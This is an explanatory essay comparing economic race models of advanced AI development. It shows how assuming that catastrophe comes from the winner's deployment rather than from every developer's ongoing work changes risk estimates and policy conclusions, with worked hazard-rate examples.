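# Catastrophe risk in AI race models: from the winner's deployment or from every contestant's work

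## What is a race model, and where can it place the danger?

A race model is a mathematical description of several developers competing to be first with a new technology. The developers, or contestants, may be firms or states. Early examples, including one that the economist Loury published in 1979, describe firms competing for a patent. The first to finish takes the prize, and the others lose what they spent. Models of the race to build advanced AI add a disaster that strikes every contestant, including the winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) name this common danger as what separates their model from the older literature.

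Researchers use models to study AI races because they have little other evidence. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) say they built their model because usable data on the AI race is lacking. Such a model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but it cannot forecast a catastrophe. One of those assumptions is whose activity can cause the disaster and when, which modellers often settle in a line or two of the set-up.

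### Prize, disaster and speed

A contestant likes its own safe victory best and the disaster least, with a rival's safe victory somewhere in between. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns a value of 1 to the contestant's own safe victory, 0 to the disaster, and 1 − e to a rival's safe victory, where e is the enmity between contestants. Enmity ranges from 0, where a contestant does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as the disaster.

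Suppose a rival is sure to win safely unless a contestant with enmity e steps in and wins instead, at a chance q of disaster. Stepping in is worth 1 − q on average and standing aside is worth 1 − e, so the contestant steps in whenever q is smaller than e. At an enmity of 0.3, it would accept any chance of disaster below 30%, for itself and everyone else, to keep a perfectly safe rival from winning.

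Racing creates a dilemma only if speed reduces safety, and modellers represent that trade-off in several ways. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. In the model of Han and colleagues, a developer that skips precautions works s times as fast as a careful one, so when s is 1.5 it finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), safety research runs alongside capability research, so a developer that arrives early has had less time to learn how to control its system.

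To predict what the contestants will do, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each contestant, from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave all of them worse off than a joint decision would, because each contestant considers only how its choice affects itself.

Gan's illustrative numbers show how wide that gap can be. The model covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI system able to automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they chose one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6%. These figures are not estimates of the real risk.

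### Danger as a rate per month

In some models, the danger builds up while the work goes on. These models use a hazard rate h, here also called the accident rate, which is the chance per month that a developer's work causes the catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

Take a project with an accident rate of 2% a month that runs for 18 months. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard, Λ, of 0.02 × 18 = 0.36. The probability of catastrophe is lower than 36%, because the 2% of the tenth month applies only to those cases in which the first nine months passed without disaster. The conversion is

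P = 1 − e^(−Λ),

where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718) and has nothing to do with enmity. With Λ = 0.36 the formula gives about 30%. The reasoning behind it is short. In a very small slice of time dt the project gets through safely with probability 1 − h·dt, and multiplying those survival chances over all the slices gives e^(−Λ).

Cumulative hazards add, so a second project with the same accident rate over the same 18 months doubles Λ to 0.72. So does a single project that runs for 36 months. Either way, the probability is about 51%, rather than the 60% that doubling the original probability would give.

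The hazard rate need not stay constant. Gan's 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard Λ of about 1.39, and three quarters of it falls in the last three of the 18 months, when capability is rising fastest. The rate therefore averages a little over 0.02 a month for the first fifteen months and roughly 0.35 a month for the last three. Two projects can have the same Λ but accumulate it at very different times, which matters for anyone who hopes to notice the danger early.

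Race models describe progress in the same way. A developer's progress rate, p_i, is the chance per month that it finishes, given that the race is still on. If one developer has a progress rate of 4% a month and its only rival has 2%, the faster one wins two-thirds of the races that somebody finishes. In general, with constant rates, developer i wins with probability p_i / (p_i + p_R), where p_R is the sum of its rivals' progress rates.

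### Four places for the danger

Suppose two developers, Careful and Careless, are racing to build an AI system. Careful has an 80% chance of finishing first, and its finished system would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. Careless has a 20% chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 30% chance. The risk of catastrophe in this race depends on whether the modeller assumes that the danger comes only from the winner's deployment or from every contestant's work.

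**The winner's deployment.** Under winner-only deployment risk, the work itself is harmless and only the winner's finished system can cause the catastrophe. Write q_i for the chance of catastrophe if developer i wins and w_i for its chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of the q's, weighted by who is likely to win:

P = w_1·q_1 + w_2·q_2 + … + w_n·q_n.

For the two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 10%. If Careless had no chance of winning, it would be 5%, however reckless Careless's engineers were. Careless could still do harm indirectly, by competing so hard that Careful cuts its own precautions. Armstrong and colleagues place the danger in the winner's deployment.

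**The most advanced project, while it runs.** Frontier hazard is the assumption that the accident rate depends only on how far the leading contestant has pushed the technology. If A_i is the capability that developer i has reached, the rate at any moment is

h = λ(max(A_1, …, A_n)),

where λ is a function that stays level or rises as the frontier advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, liken this to an unknown threshold somewhere ahead: disaster strikes when the leader crosses it, and a rival close behind on the same ground makes no difference. In that paper the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it, so it ends when the developers stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the same two economists tie the rate to the leader's distance above a safety threshold that rises over time, and there a pause leaves the danger in place until safety has caught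 up.

**Every project, while it runs.** Under additive hazard each contestant's work carries an accident rate of its own, and the rates add:

Λ = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) × T,

for constant rates and a race of T months. Gan adopts this arrangement. Each lab runs its own frontier, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Suppose Careful's work carries a rate of 0.5% a month and Careless's 2%, and the race lasts 18 months. Then Λ is 0.45 and the probability of catastrophe is about 36%, with four fifths of the cumulative hazard coming from the developer that will probably lose. If only Careful's rate counted, because Careful was in front throughout, the probability would be about 9%.

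**Every system deployed after the race.** Suppose that a safe victory does not stop the others, and the runners-up, the contestants that finish after the winner, go on to deploy systems of their own. The world then has to survive each deployment in turn, so the survival chances multiply:

P = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_n).

With the same q's as in the first calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or 33.5%, compared with 10% when only the winner's deployment can cause one.

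| Where the danger arises | Who creates it | When | Does a loser's carelessness matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's deployment | The winner | When its finished system goes into use | Only through the pressure it puts on the winner |
| Frontier hazard | The most advanced contestant | While it pushes the frontier forward | Only for the time the loser was in front |
| Additive hazard | Every contestant | Every month that its project runs | Yes, from the first month, whoever wins |
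| Runner-up deployment | Every contestant that deploys | After the race as well as at its end | Yes, if the loser deploys its system |

Jensen and colleagues compare two of these possibilities. In their base case, each developer has an independent chance of causing the disaster, whoever wins, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of the developers' individual chances of not causing it. In the alternate case, only the winner can cause it. Every developer makes its choices once, so the model does not track time. The product can therefore represent accidents during the work as well as a series of deployments, since multiplying survival chances is equivalent to adding cumulative hazards.

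Some models don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) describe two states that may each try to use a risky technology before they fully understand it. An attempt by either state, leader or laggard, can cause a disaster that harms both. The first successful attempt ends the game, so a laggard's recklessness adds to the danger only until its rival succeeds.

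### A private setback is a different thing

In all four arrangements, the contestants share the catastrophe. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, every developer bears a loss when the disaster happens. In *Racing to the Precipice*, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the disaster sets every firm's payoff to zero. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a military technology whose failure affects all states.

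A "shared" disaster is usually one shared among the contestants, and each may count only a modest loss from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses of the rest of society.

Han and colleagues instead model the danger as a private setback. In their evolutionary model, developers copy whichever behaviour has been earning more rather than calculating an equilibrium. A developer that ignores precautions throughout suffers a setback with probability p_r and loses its own gains, while a careful rival keeps everything it has earned. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps this rule and places the same race on networks where some developers have more connections than others.

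In a short race where the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, the results depend on two thresholds for p_r, the probability that a careless winner loses the prize. Two careless developers reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, so the careful pair earns more per round on average when s(1 − p_r) is below 1, that is, when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, this threshold is 33%. Careful behaviour spreads by imitation only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% for the same s, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would gain from care, but carelessness still takes over.

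In their supplement, Han and colleagues let the setback spread, so that the careful rival loses a fraction γ of its gains when the careless developer loses its own. The setback is private when γ = 0 and destroys the gains of both when γ = 1. In the short race, the two thresholds do not change, because a careful developer that meets a careless one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left for the disaster to destroy. This is a race with enmity e close to 1, where defeat and disaster are about equally bad.

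Sharing the setback does affect long races, where developers depend on what they earn each round. Carelessness becomes more common in these races as γ rises, because a careful developer can now lose earnings to its rival's accident and so gains less from being careful.

A private setback also gives a careless developer more reason for caution than a shared catastrophe does, because the developer bears all the harm from its own accidents. When the harm reaches everyone, the developer ignores the part that falls on others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Results from private-setback models may therefore not hold for a shared catastrophe and need a separate check, although they do hold in the short race above.

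### Which conclusions survive a change of assumption

The same caution applies among shared-catastrophe models. Moving the danger from one row of the table to another can preserve, weaken or reverse practical conclusions about how a developer that has fallen behind will act, whether a longer race is safer, and whether the world gains when a trailing developer gives up.

Jensen and colleagues ask how the price of computing power affects safety under two assumptions about where the danger comes from. Two of their claims hold under both. When developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if raising performance makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, since that developer no longer has to skimp on safety to win.

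Their later claims, about which developer to subsidise when developers differ in skill or caution, depend on whether the model places the danger in the winner's deployment or in every contestant's work. One would expect the dependence to begin roughly there. When developers are identical, the danger is the same whoever wins, and both formulas give a lower risk as the common level of safety rises. When they differ, a modeller has to decide whether the loser's carelessness adds to the danger.

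## Why do many AI race models let only the winner's system cause a catastrophe?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the outcome of the race depends only on the safety of the winning team. They argue in a footnote that if a team's careless AI causes a disaster first, that team has thereby won the race to build the first AI. They released the model as a technical report in 2013 and as an article in 2016, and other researchers have built on it since.

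### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In this model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but skill can make up for the delay. When µ is small, teams differ little in skill, and a team gains most by dropping precautions. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race.

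The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes the disaster with probability 1 − s, so q_i equals 1 − s_i. With e for enmity, as before, and s_top for the winner's safety level, the average payoffs are

- s_top for the winner, and
- (1 − e) × s_top for each loser.

A loser's own safety level appears in neither line.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth a little less than s − Δ to the second team, because a winner's average payoff equals its safety level. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

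s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1:

s_top = min(1, Δ/e).

Suppose three teams have capabilities 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, so the lead Δ is 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. The table shows the second team's choice at different levels of caution by the leader.

| Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it overtakes (just under) | Second team's payoff if it stays behind | What it does |
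|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Overtakes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Overtakes |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Overtakes |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Stays behind |

The leader has a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team is just behind it, with a safety level of 0.1. The third team has no influence, because even with no precautions it would score 0.5 against the leader's 0.8. The leader's average payoff is 0.2 and the others get 0.1 each. If all three had taken full precautions, the same team would have won and the payoffs would have been 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so racing cuts every team's average payoff by four fifths.

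Safety levels between 0.1 and 0.2 are also Nash equilibria of this example, but they require the second team to choose a level so low that it would rather lose than win at that level. Armstrong and colleagues use the highest level, where the second team does not want to compete further.

The leader's safety depends only on the ratio of its lead to the enmity. If the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leader's safety would be 0.6. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.1, the leader could choose full safety. This is why the second team's position, and whether that team stays in the race, matter so much in the model.

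*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this dependence on enmity to windfall clauses, under which the winner has committed in advance to give a share of its profits to good causes. If the contestants value those causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. A pledge of 80% would cut enmity to 0.1 and allow full safety. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it makes the race safer solely by giving the losers less reason to threaten the winner.

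### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no one's capability, including their own. They wrote in 2013 that real AI research was close to the second case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5.

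| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they choose precautions suited to an average race. A leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it.

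More teams bring more danger in this table, but the pattern can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 instead of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This argument assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the risks taken by losing teams don't count.

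### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a team freely chooses its precautions, and more precautions slow it down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of building AGI first, while resources devoted to safety lower the risk of "doom" and delay AGI's arrival.

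When the economists spread a fixed industry-wide pool of resources over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in doom. Up to a certain number of firms, which they call the critical market size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

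A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, doom costs every firm 150, and competition has reduced safety until a safe AGI and doom are equally likely. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, while losing to an equally careless rival is worth −75. Each firm would prefer that nobody built the system, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it itself. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article about the research from the authors' public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). Firms outside the market suffer the catastrophe anyway, she says, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

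In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of doom, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources raise the risk. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, rather than taxing or restricting resources across the board.

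The most natural reading of the model is that doom risk depends only on the safety of the firm that reaches AGI first. Dziuda's explanation needs something like this. A firm "may as well" take part only if doing so adds little or no danger, which is true when its project finishes first in place of a rival's. If each firm's work could cause doom separately, staying out would remove one source of danger, and the firm would have to weigh that against its chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh also place the model among those where only the winner's safety matters, describing it as the 2013 game with market structure added.

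This assumption affects the policy advice drawn from a model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious, publicly funded project can improve welfare in some circumstances. If only the winner's system is dangerous, such a project makes the world safer whenever it wins, and if it loses, it affects the danger only by changing how hard the others race. If every project could cause an accident during development, the public one would add some danger as soon as it began work.

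The effect of the number of contestants also depends on other modelling choices. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) has players choose how far to restrict a risky activity while they compete for a prize. In equilibrium they all choose the same level, even when they value the prize differently, and whether a level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Two competitors are enough to create danger, but adding more reduces recklessness, which is the opposite of what happens when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms.

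### Does a shared loss drop out of the decision to deploy?

Dziuda's remark rests on an argument that Tan (2026) works out in full in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models a preemption game, in which each contestant chooses when to act and gains by acting first. Two states, meant to represent the United States and China, can both deploy AGI. The longer they wait, the more safety research they complete and the lower the chance q of disaster. The game ends as soon as one deploys.

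Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each state suffers in a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the average payoffs are

- deploying first: (1 − q)V − qD − I
- letting the rival deploy: −qD

The term −qD appears in both lines. A state deciding whether to go first subtracts the second line from the first, and the loss disappears:

(1 − q)V − I.

A contestant deploys once V exceeds I/(1 − q), so the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the race ends. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

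With a cost of 10 and a 20% chance of disaster, a state deploys as soon as V passes 12.5. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", the state deploys at an expected loss because letting the rival deploy would be worse. At a V of 20, for example, deploying is worth −14 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. A worse disaster widens the region. With a loss of 1,000, the state still deploys once V passes 12.5, but the region extends up to 262.5.

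The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the rival will deploy if the state holds back. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding back preserves the peace, so the full harm of war counts against striking first. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan reconciles the two results by saying that states in the 2025 model are still deciding whether to race, while in Tan's the race is under way and each state assumes the other will accelerate.

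The other assumption is that the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys. One system goes into use in either case, and the state that stands aside, the follower, adds no risk of its own. Tan relaxes part of this by letting a state believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. The gain from going first then becomes

(1 − q_own)V − I + D(q_rival − q_own),

and the size of the disaster is back in the decision. Take a state that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 25%. With D at 100, it deploys when V passes 6.25 instead of 12.5. With D at 1,000, it deploys however little the AGI is worth. Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium", and it makes the states that most fear a catastrophe the quickest to deploy.

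When a contestant's participation adds danger, the same formula implies that a worse catastrophe makes the state more cautious. Here q_own is the total chance of disaster if the state stays in the race and deploys first, and q_rival is the total chance if it stops. Suppose these are 25% and 20%, because the state's own project could cause an accident on the way or because the rival would go on to deploy a second system. The state then deploys only when V exceeds 20 if the disaster is a loss of 100, and only when V exceeds 80 if it is a loss of 1,000.

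| | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk whoever deploys | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Taking part adds five percentage points of risk | 20 | 80 |
| Own system five percentage points safer than the rival's | 6.25 | Any value |

*Value of AGI above which a state deploys, with a deployment cost of 10.*

Tan's conclusion that the scale of the disaster never deters anyone holds only when taking part adds almost no danger, because five percentage points of added risk are enough to restore a good deal of deterrence. Tan extends the result to more than two players, arguing that the loss still appears in every payoff. The same condition applies there and becomes harder to meet as the number of active projects grows.

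Tan's proposed remedies also work by making the two payoffs differ. A regulator could require the deployer to post collateral, which it would lose if it deployed an uncertified system. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, an expected charge based on a liability of 200 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level a planner who counted both states' losses would choose. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe and suggests smaller sums for survivable disasters. Both remedies apply at the moment of deployment, and neither gives a state that is behind any reason to make its own work safer.

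### What has to be true for only the winner to matter

The assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe is reasonable if unfinished systems do no serious harm, the first finished system decides the future for everyone, and the losers stop once somebody has won.

The idea that AI could improve very quickly supports all of these assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues start from the view that the first true AIs are likely to be extremely powerful, citing a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. If that happens quickly, an AI project is harmless until it crosses a threshold, and soon afterwards its system is too powerful for any rival to catch, so a second project has hardly any time to do damage. If progress is more gradual, each assumption needs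 its own support.

The 2013 report's model assumes that unfinished systems are harmless. If a careless team causes a disaster before any other team finishes, a footnote counts that team as the winner. This makes sense if only finished systems can cause disasters. In the example with three teams, the team with a capability of 0.5 could abandon every precaution and still come last. If its half-built system caused a catastrophe a month before the leader finished, the footnote would count it as the winner but the scores would not, so the model cannot represent this event.

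Other dangerous technologies do cause harm while people are still working on them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, although nobody had used it as a weapon. Whether AI can do so too depends on what a system can reach while its developers train and test it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger comes from development rather than use. Gan's model counts danger only until an AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which is about when the danger begins in a winner-only model. Gan assumes that such a system, if still under control, can help make its successors safe.

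A defender of the winner-only assumption might reply that weak systems can do little harm, so nearly all the danger comes late. Gan's numbers, which put most of the danger in the last three months, partly support this. But late danger can still come from more than one developer. If three labs are close together in those months, all three are running systems of nearly the same capability.

Many authors who write about AI races accept that the first system is decisive. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the first AGI as potentially world-dominating, and Tan assumes that the follower's share of the prize is close to zero. "Decisive" can mean that the winner takes the whole prize or that a safe victory ends the danger, but a model needs only the second assumption to leave out the losers' systems. Armstrong and colleagues represent the first with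 enmity and build the second into the structure of their model. Even at an enmity of 0.1, which is far from winner-takes-all, only the winner's system can cause the disaster.

Polborn introduces his paper with the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942, when each side had reason to think that the first to succeed would have a decisive advantage in the war. The United States succeeded first, in 1945, and gained a great advantage in that war, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later and several other countries followed. Much of the nuclear danger since then has come from there being more than one nuclear power. An AI that could improve itself very quickly might give its owner a more lasting lead than the bomb did, but that would have to be shown separately.

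One reason is the assumption that the losers stop. A winner might forbid further projects, or its system might protect the world against later systems, but the 2013 model includes neither mechanism and ends when one team finishes. In the example, the second team has nine tenths of the leader's capability and is prepared to deploy a system with a 90% chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it still has something to lose after its rival's safe victory, but it may also have something to gain by finishing. Whether it would continue depends on its incentives and the winner's power, and the answer can change the total risk several times over.

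### A simpler model to solve

Modellers also choose the winner-only assumption because it makes the mathematics manageable. The result s_top = min(1, Δ/e) takes a few lines to derive because the second team compares only two payoffs, both of which depend on the winner's safety level, and the third team can be ignored.

If every team's safety counted, the chance of avoiding disaster in the example would be the product s_1 × s_2 × s_3. The second team's precautions would then affect its payoff even when it lost. It could no longer keep its safety level at 0.1 without lowering that payoff, since this alone would make a disaster 90% likely. The third team, which cannot win, would also have to choose a safety level, and the modeller would have to solve for all three choices at once.

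The 2013 model is also static, so each team makes one choice and the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this leaves out whether contestants can observe one another and coordinate during the race. Tan's model includes time, but it derives its thresholds from the payoffs at the moment of deployment, so they do not depend on how the value of AGI changed before then. If a catastrophe can happen only at deployment, a modeller needs one probability of disaster per developer and no monthly accident rate.

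Simplicity is a good reason to begin with the winner-only assumption, and the 2013 report describes its model as a simple one that others could refine. But simplicity is not evidence that the assumption is true of a particular technology. The simplification also leaves out what one would need to test it. The model does not represent time, so a trailing developer's project cannot run for an extra year, and a slower race can change the danger only through the safety level that the winner chooses.

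## What changes when every developer's work can cause the accident?

If the work itself is dangerous, the length of the race matters, so a model has to include time. Economists studying patents had built such models by the early 1980s. In these models, a firm can spend more to make an early finish more likely, but it cannot choose its finish date.

### Patent races

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one investment at the start, which gives it a constant progress rate. The firms' finishing dates are independent, so their rates add. If one firm has a progress rate of 4% a month and another has 2%, their combined rate is 6% a month, and the first firm finishes after about 17 months on average. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, as in the formula p_i / (p_i + p_R). When more firms enter, each invests less, but the innovation still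 arrives sooner on average.

Lee and Wilde (1980) replied to Loury in a paper with the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, and changed how firms pay. Their firms spend money every month until somebody wins, and each firm invests more when it has more rivals. This reverses Loury's result because an extra rival always lowers a firm's chance of winning, but lowers its expected costs only if it can stop paying when the race ends.

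*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms change their rate of work during the race. More rivals again make each firm work harder if the winner keeps the whole reward, but may make each firm work less if imitators can take part of it.

These models don't include disasters, but Lee and Wilde's monthly cost behaves much like an accident rate, because it accumulates until somebody wins the race.

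### A race with two rates

The following simplified race is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Contestant i has a constant progress rate p_i and a constant accident rate h_i. The race ends when someone finishes or someone's work causes the catastrophe. The losers stop work as soon as someone wins, and the winner's finished system is safe.

Write Σp for the sum of all the progress rates and Σh for the sum of all the accident rates. In a very short time dt, somebody finishes with probability Σp·dt, and an accident happens with probability Σh·dt. If the race ends in that moment, the chance that an accident ended it is Σh divided by the two sums together. The rates are constant, so this is true at every moment and therefore for the race as a whole:

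P = Σh / (Σh + Σp).

A single developer with a progress rate of 4% a month and an accident rate of 1% a month has a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of causing the catastrophe before it finishes. Without accidents, it would take 25 months on average. If it always took exactly 25 months, the risk would be slightly higher, at 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Varying project length lowers the risk because a catastrophe can happen only once, so an unusually long project adds less to the probability than an unusually short one takes away.

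Under winner-only deployment risk, the accident rates are zero and developer i's finished system causes the catastrophe with probability q_i. The probability is then

P = Σp·q / Σp,

where Σp·q means each contestant's progress rate times its own q, added up. This is the weighted average from the earlier comparison, with each developer's chance of winning written as its share of the progress rates.

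In the Careful and Careless example, the accident rates are 0.5% and 2% a month, and progress rates of 4% and 1% a month give Careful its 80% chance of finishing first. With additive hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 2.5/7.5, or 33%. Careless's work causes a catastrophe in 27% of races and Careful's in 7%. Careful wins safely in 53% of races and Careless in 13%.

The same two developers gave a risk of 10% under the winner-only assumption, but some of the gap between 10% and 33% arises because an accident rate of 2% a month does not correspond to a 30% chance of disaster at deployment. A fairer comparison gives each developer, working alone, the same chance of causing a catastrophe under both assumptions. That chance is 0.5/4.5, or 11%, for Careful and 2/3, or 67%, for Careless. Using these figures as the two q's gives a winner-only risk of 22%, still well below 33%.

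The remaining difference comes from the weight each developer gets. Under winner-only risk, Careless's 67% has a weight of 20%, its chance of finishing first. Under additive hazard, the weight is 40%, because Careless can end the race by an accident as well as by finishing, and its monthly rates for the two add up to 3 of the 7.5 percentage points for all developers. The difference is greatest for a developer that makes no progress. If Careless's progress rate were zero, the winner-only risk would fall to 11%, while the additive risk would rise to 38%.

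A modeller who believes in both dangers can put them in one formula:

P = (Σh + Σp·q) / (Σh + Σp).

With the original q's of 5% and 30% and the same accident rates, the probability of catastrophe for Careful and Careless is 40%.

### Identical contestants cancel out

It seems obvious that if every project can cause the catastrophe, more projects must mean more danger. In the two-rate race, this is false when the projects are identical. With n of them,

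P = n·h / (n·h + n·p) = h / (h + p),

and the number of contestants disappears. Two developers with a progress rate of 4% and an accident rate of 1% create twice the danger per month of one, but somebody finishes in half the time. The risk is 20% with one developer, with two or with ten. Size doesn't matter either. A project with a tenth of the leader's progress rate and a tenth of its accident rate leaves the risk where it was, because only the ratio of the two rates counts.

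So in this race, the additive and winner-only assumptions both give a 20% risk for identical developers, however many there are. The results differ when a developer's accident rate is out of proportion to its chance of finishing. The ratio between the two also determines whether that developer would reduce the danger by leaving.

The cancelling depends on the losers stopping when one project wins, as they do in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race. If every project ran its full course, the overall chance of survival would be the product of the projects' individual chances, as in the base case of Jensen and colleagues.

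| Identical developers, each with a 20% risk alone | Race stops at the first finish | Every project runs its full course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |

The cancelling also depends on breakthroughs being random, because a second developer shortens the race by adding another chance of an early one. In Gan's model, the computing power a lab puts into research fully determines its arrival date, so three equal labs all arrive in month 18 and a fourth would arrive with them. If each lab carries a third of Gan's cumulative hazard of 1.39, and the pace stays the same, the probability of catastrophe is 37% with one lab, 60% with two, 75% with three and 84% with four.

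How much an extra developer shortens the race therefore matters as much as how much danger it adds. If progress comes from scattered discoveries that anyone might make first, the two-rate race is a reasonable model. If it comes mainly from building larger computers on a known schedule, Gan's arrangement fits better, and extra projects add danger without ending the race much sooner.

### What rivals do to the pace

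So far, each contestant's progress and accident rates have stayed the same however many rivals it had. The patent-race models suggest that competition would change these rates, in a direction that depends on how contestants pay. Suppose that the accident rate grows in proportion to spending while the progress rate grows only with its square root, so that doubling the spending raises progress by about 41%. Developers with a progress rate of 4% and an accident rate of 1% start with a risk of 20%. The risk rises to 26% if competition makes each of them double its spending, as it might in Lee and Wilde's race, and falls to 15% if competition makes each halve its spending, as it might in Loury's.

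The square root is an assumption. If progress and danger rose in the same proportion, spending would cancel out, as the number of contestants did. So the additive assumption alone isn't enough to determine whether competition makes a race more dangerous. That also depends on whether working faster raises the accident rate by a larger proportion than it raises progress.

Gan models this case for labs that choose their own pace, and measures their reluctance to slow down with a "hurdle". The hurdle is how much a month's delay to all the labs would have to reduce cumulative hazard before a lab is willing to slow down. When three labs choose one pace together, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, because they prefer to earn profits sooner. When they race, it is 8.3%. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, and the hazard externality, the danger to others that each lab ignores, adds 0.5.

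In Gan's model, labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research when they compete for a prize and ignore the danger to others. That falls to 3.1% if they account for the danger but still compete, and to 0.33% if they ignore the danger but have no prize to compete for. These figures suggest that wanting to win matters much more than ignoring the danger to others, but that the two effects strengthen each other. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would produce the 50%, so the contest's share of the effect follows partly from that target.

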